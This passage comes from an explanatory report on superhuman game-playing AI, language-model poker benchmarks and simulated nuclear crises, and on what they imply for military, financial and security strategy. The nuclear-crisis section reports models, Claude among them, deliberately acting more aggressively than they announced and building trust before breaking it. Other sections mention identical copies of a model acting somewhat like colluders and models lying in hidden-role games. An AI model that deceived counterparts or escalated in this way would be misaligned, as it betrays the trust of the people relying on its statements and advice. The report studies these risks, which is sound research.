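Ataraxos and the Generals.io player would be the easiest of the strongest programs to test. Their creators have published the code, and training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, so another team could train a copy and then train an attacker against it. For Ataraxos, that would be a more demanding test than another 20 games against a champion.

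## What success in games implies for real-world strategy and risk

Ataraxos, the superhuman Stratego program, cost less than $8,000 to train, so many organizations could afford its methods. Sokota and colleagues name financial markets, military conflict and negotiation as real settings with hidden information. They conclude that practical AI is within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". How far success in games carries over depends largely on how many real problems can be simulated this way.

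### What the winning programs relied on

Poker, Stratego and StarCraft II have fixed rules that a computer can apply exactly, and each game ends in an undisputed result. A program can therefore play millions of practice games, and its mistakes waste only computing time. The table shows whether four real activities meet these conditions.

| | Rules | Simulator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions | Written down in advance | Easy for the bidding, hard for what rivals think the goods are worth | Profit |
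| Cyber defense | Open, since attackers may use flaws nobody knew about | Possible for a simplified network | Damage prevented, which is hard to price |
| Military planning | Few | Wargames, whose assumptions are hard to test in peacetime | Disputed, because it mixes territory, lives and politics |
| Negotiation | Few, since either side can propose new terms | Needs a model of how people respond | Different for each side, and partly hidden |

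Auctions are the real-world setting most like a game. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, write that traders think Liar's Poker, a bluffing game once popular on Wall Street, teaches skills useful in auctions of government bonds, electricity and radio spectrum. But most auctions have more than two bidders, so equilibrium play does not guarantee a bidder a good result.

A simulator can be useful without being perfect. If it predicts the average result of every pair of strategies in a two-player zero-sum contest to within δ, an equilibrium strategy computed in it has an exploitability of at most 2δ in the real contest. Up to δ comes from error in the simulated value of the contest, and up to δ more comes from the strategy doing worse in reality than in the simulator. For example, if a simulated attack on a network never misstates the average damage by more than $1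 million, a defender who follows the simulated equilibrium gives up at most $2 million on average.

This guarantee fails if the real opponent can do something the simulator leaves out. Small abstract poker games had the same weakness. In war and cyber defense, opponents search for such gaps.

### The case for and against wider use

The best argument that these limits are falling starts with Ataraxos, which was cheap and whose design worked well in other games. Programs can also learn a simulator instead of relying on one that people wrote. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes a program that learns a model of a two-player game with hidden information and trains inside it, which speeds up the early and middle stages of learning. Language models may not need a simulator, since their training data includes a great deal about auctions, wars and negotiations.

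Every superhuman program in this field plays a game with complete, published rules. *NashDreamer* reports difficulty even with tiny Leduc hold'em, because learned models handle frequent chance events badly. Its researchers have not yet tested it in much larger environments. A learned model also has little information to use when an enemy invents a tactic that never occurred in training.

People are even harder to simulate, as DORA's poor results with human Diplomacy players showed. So progress has been much greater in computing good strategies than in describing real problems to the computer.

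### Military, financial and security uses

Tuomas Sandholm, who led the Libratus project, founded a company called Strategy Robot in early 2018 to adapt Libratus's methods for government wargames and simulations. According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*, public records show that the company received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million that August. Monch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme* describes the purpose as applying Sandholm's algorithms to military simulations. The contract is evidence of the Army's interest, but does not show that the methods improved any real plan.

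DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on real-time wargames. Defense Daily's *DARPA Awards Northrop Grumman for AI Work Under Gamebreaker Program* reports that the program aimed to find strategies that would give the United States an advantage in a military deadlock.

Later projects rely more on language models than on the methods that won at poker. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) describes Thunderforge, a Scale AI system that combines language models with simulations and wargames to help commanders plan campaigns. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame experiment, run in November 2025 to test whether people and AI could work together in such games. In August 2026, Fore's *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming* (2026) reported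 another large contract.

In finance, the documented link to poker is recruitment. Sreedhar (2026), in *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard*, notes that quantitative trading firms have long used poker to recruit because they value skill at estimating probabilities. The trading firm Citadel Securities co-hosted the student tournament, which offered a $100,000 grand prize. This does not show that trading firms use equilibrium-finding algorithms to trade, though a firm that did would have good reason to keep it secret.

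Security applications are mostly at the research stage. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) compares language models' choices as network defenders with the best strategies that game-theoretic optimization finds. The models often came up with strong defenses, but small changes in the problem's presentation could lead to much worse ones. The researchers suggest having a language model propose strategies and a solver check and refine them.

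Work on games may also have influenced how language models reason, though less directly. Libratus, Pluribus and Ataraxos all improved their play by doing extra computation on the current decision, as reasoning models do before they answer. Dewey and colleagues draw this comparison and note that most breakthrough game programs computed during play. But a poker program searches an explicit tree of possible actions, while a reasoning model generates text. The similarity alone does not establish that work on games led to reasoning models.

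### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose language models are much weaker at poker than specialized programs, but they are improving fast. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard's near-equilibrium program, and used AIVAT, a variance-reduction method, to remove much of the luck from the results. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 ± 30 thousandths of a big blind per hand. GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost more than eight times as much.

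Some of the errors were basic. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, such as by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. It also varied its actions too little. When it re-raised before the flop, it almost always held one of the best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold. The benchmark program does not adapt to its opponents and so cannot take advantage of such habits, which means the reported losses understate how exploitable the models are.

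In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) sharply reduced language models' poker losses without training the models. Their software describes the situation, looks up advice written by expert players and narrows the choice to reasonable actions. The language model then picks one. The table shows losses to the same GTO Wizard program.

| Model | Loss with an ordinary prompt, mbb per hand | Loss with PokerSkill, mbb per hand |
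|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |

With PokerSkill, all three language models lost less than half as much on average as the specialized program Slumbot did to the same opponent. PokerSkill uses no solver during play, but much of its advice comes from solvers. This shows that language models can apply expert knowledge better than they can work it out during play.

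Other contests pit the models against one another. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 900,000 poker hands among ten models that were leading in February 2026. They dealt every set of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2 won by far the most, at 466 mbb per hand, and came out ahead against each of the other nine.

Skill at one game did not predict skill at the others. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and was one of the two best at Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and lying, but finished eighth of ten in poker. A single score for "strategic ability" would hide these differences. By November, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues had extended the platform to ten games, including bargaining, and rated the skills each game demands (*Schedule, Rank, Profile*, 2026).

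In *Poker Arena* (2026), which covers seven models, memory of earlier hands helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude. The results come from only 1,000 hands in 50 tournaments, so luck could account for some of the differences.

Liar's Poker is a better test of play among several opponents, because nobody folds early. Players hold hidden digits and make rising bids on how often a digit appears in all the hands combined, until everyone else challenges the last bid. Dewey and colleagues trained a program called Solly for a small version of the game, using the method behind DeepNash. Against experienced Wall Street players, Solly won 48% of 100 two-player hands and 54% of 100 three-player hands, but these were too few hands to show that either side was better. Against OpenAI's o3, it won 55% of 1,000 hands.

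The o3 model bid according to the odds and assumed others did the same. In three-player games, this helped whichever copy of o3 bid after the other, because each copy's bids revealed its digits. The second copy won 15 points per 100 rounds, Solly lost 3 and the first copy lost 12. The copies had not agreed to cooperate, but their identical habits had an effect somewhat like collusion. When the researchers showed newer models Solly's recommended probabilities, most played better, and some beat Solly. With those probabilities, GPT-5.4 also needed less than a quarter as much reasoning text per decision.

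### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how language models bluff when the stakes are nuclear war rather than poker chips. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

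The percentages below show how often each model reached a given level in its 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| Model | Wins against other models | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

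GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose full nuclear war. It reached it twice, both times because a rule meant to imitate accidents occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. Gemini chose it once. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's summary for general readers, also reports that opponents de-escalated after only 25% of tactical nuclear attacks.

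Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on roughly three quarters of turns, and Gemini did so on half. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when stakes were low, but were usually more aggressive than announced once the crisis grew serious. In its written reasoning, Claude sometimes described exploiting the opponent's expectations, so at least some of these mismatches were deliberate.

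### What the wargames can show

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a very different result from a similar crisis. In the first version, two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war. Giving one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons did not change that. But when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets, whereas other analysts blame training texts full of deterrence theory and threats.

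They ran each version only a few times and say they can't decide between the explanations. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. Payne's results do give the objectives explanation some support. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The situation therefore made a large difference to how the same model played, although the deadline games also had different scenarios. Training may still affect how a model pursues whatever goal it receives.

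Models' answers can also depend on how the questions are worded. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites studies in which models' survey answers changed with rewording and became closer to random when researchers shuffled the options. Its own tests therefore repeat each scenario with shuffled answers and different framing. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English, and examines whether other languages make models more restrained.

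These objections make Payne's percentages a poor forecast of what a model would advise in a real crisis. But they offer less reassurance about safety, because a model is hazardous if its advice depends on how the prompt is phrased. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody can currently verify that an advanced model won't make decisions leading to catastrophic escalation. It describes two countries that sign an arms control agreement, with each relying on its own model to carry it out.

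### Four risks and the replies to them

If training an AI with strong strategic skills costs only thousands of dollars, criminals and small states could afford it too. *NashDreamer* aims to automate cyber defense but acknowledges that its method could also train attackers. It argues that publishing the method lets defenders train against equally capable opponents. Game theory partly supports this argument, because equilibrium play limits a defender's losses to any single attacker. But a defender who plays perfectly may still lose on average, as the first player in Kuhn poker does, and defenders must also adopt the method to benefit. For now, the need for an accurate simulator probably limits misuse more than cost does.

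A more persuasive successor to CICERO could manipulate people in pursuit of a plan. CICERO was less persuasive than people, and players who knew about it could usually recognize it. These limits are less reassuring for newer models, which lie skillfully in hidden-role games and, in Payne's simulations, built trust before breaking it. Most of this newer evidence comes from models deceiving other models, so we can infer little from it about how often they would deceive people. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that games such as Werewolf are a safe place to study the problem because they also test how well models detect lies.

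**Faster escalation.** *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that some states may hand over decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Several nations have given assurances that they won't, but a weaker state that is losing ground might be tempted to. The Soviet "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions is a precedent. Payne also cites research suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more believable because it reduces human control. The paper on the AI race concedes that AI might decide more rationally than people, but the simulations don't support relying on that, since GPT-5.2 recognized its own forecasting weaknesses and kept making the same errors.

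**Training to win where cooperation is needed.** A two-player zero-sum game has no outcome that is better for both sides, so a program trained only on such games never learns to look for one. In a nuclear crisis, both sides can lose everything. A poorly chosen training score could make this worse. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint and lost every game against another model, so training models on those results would reward escalation.

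The natural reply is to change the score, for example by counting a nuclear war as a loss for both sides. But governments would have to agree on what counts as a good outcome before anyone could train a program to seek it. Researchers have also trained programs to cooperate in Hanabi and built ones that keep agreements in Diplomacy, but the Diplomacy agreements were exact and easy to check, and agreements between governments in a crisis often are not.
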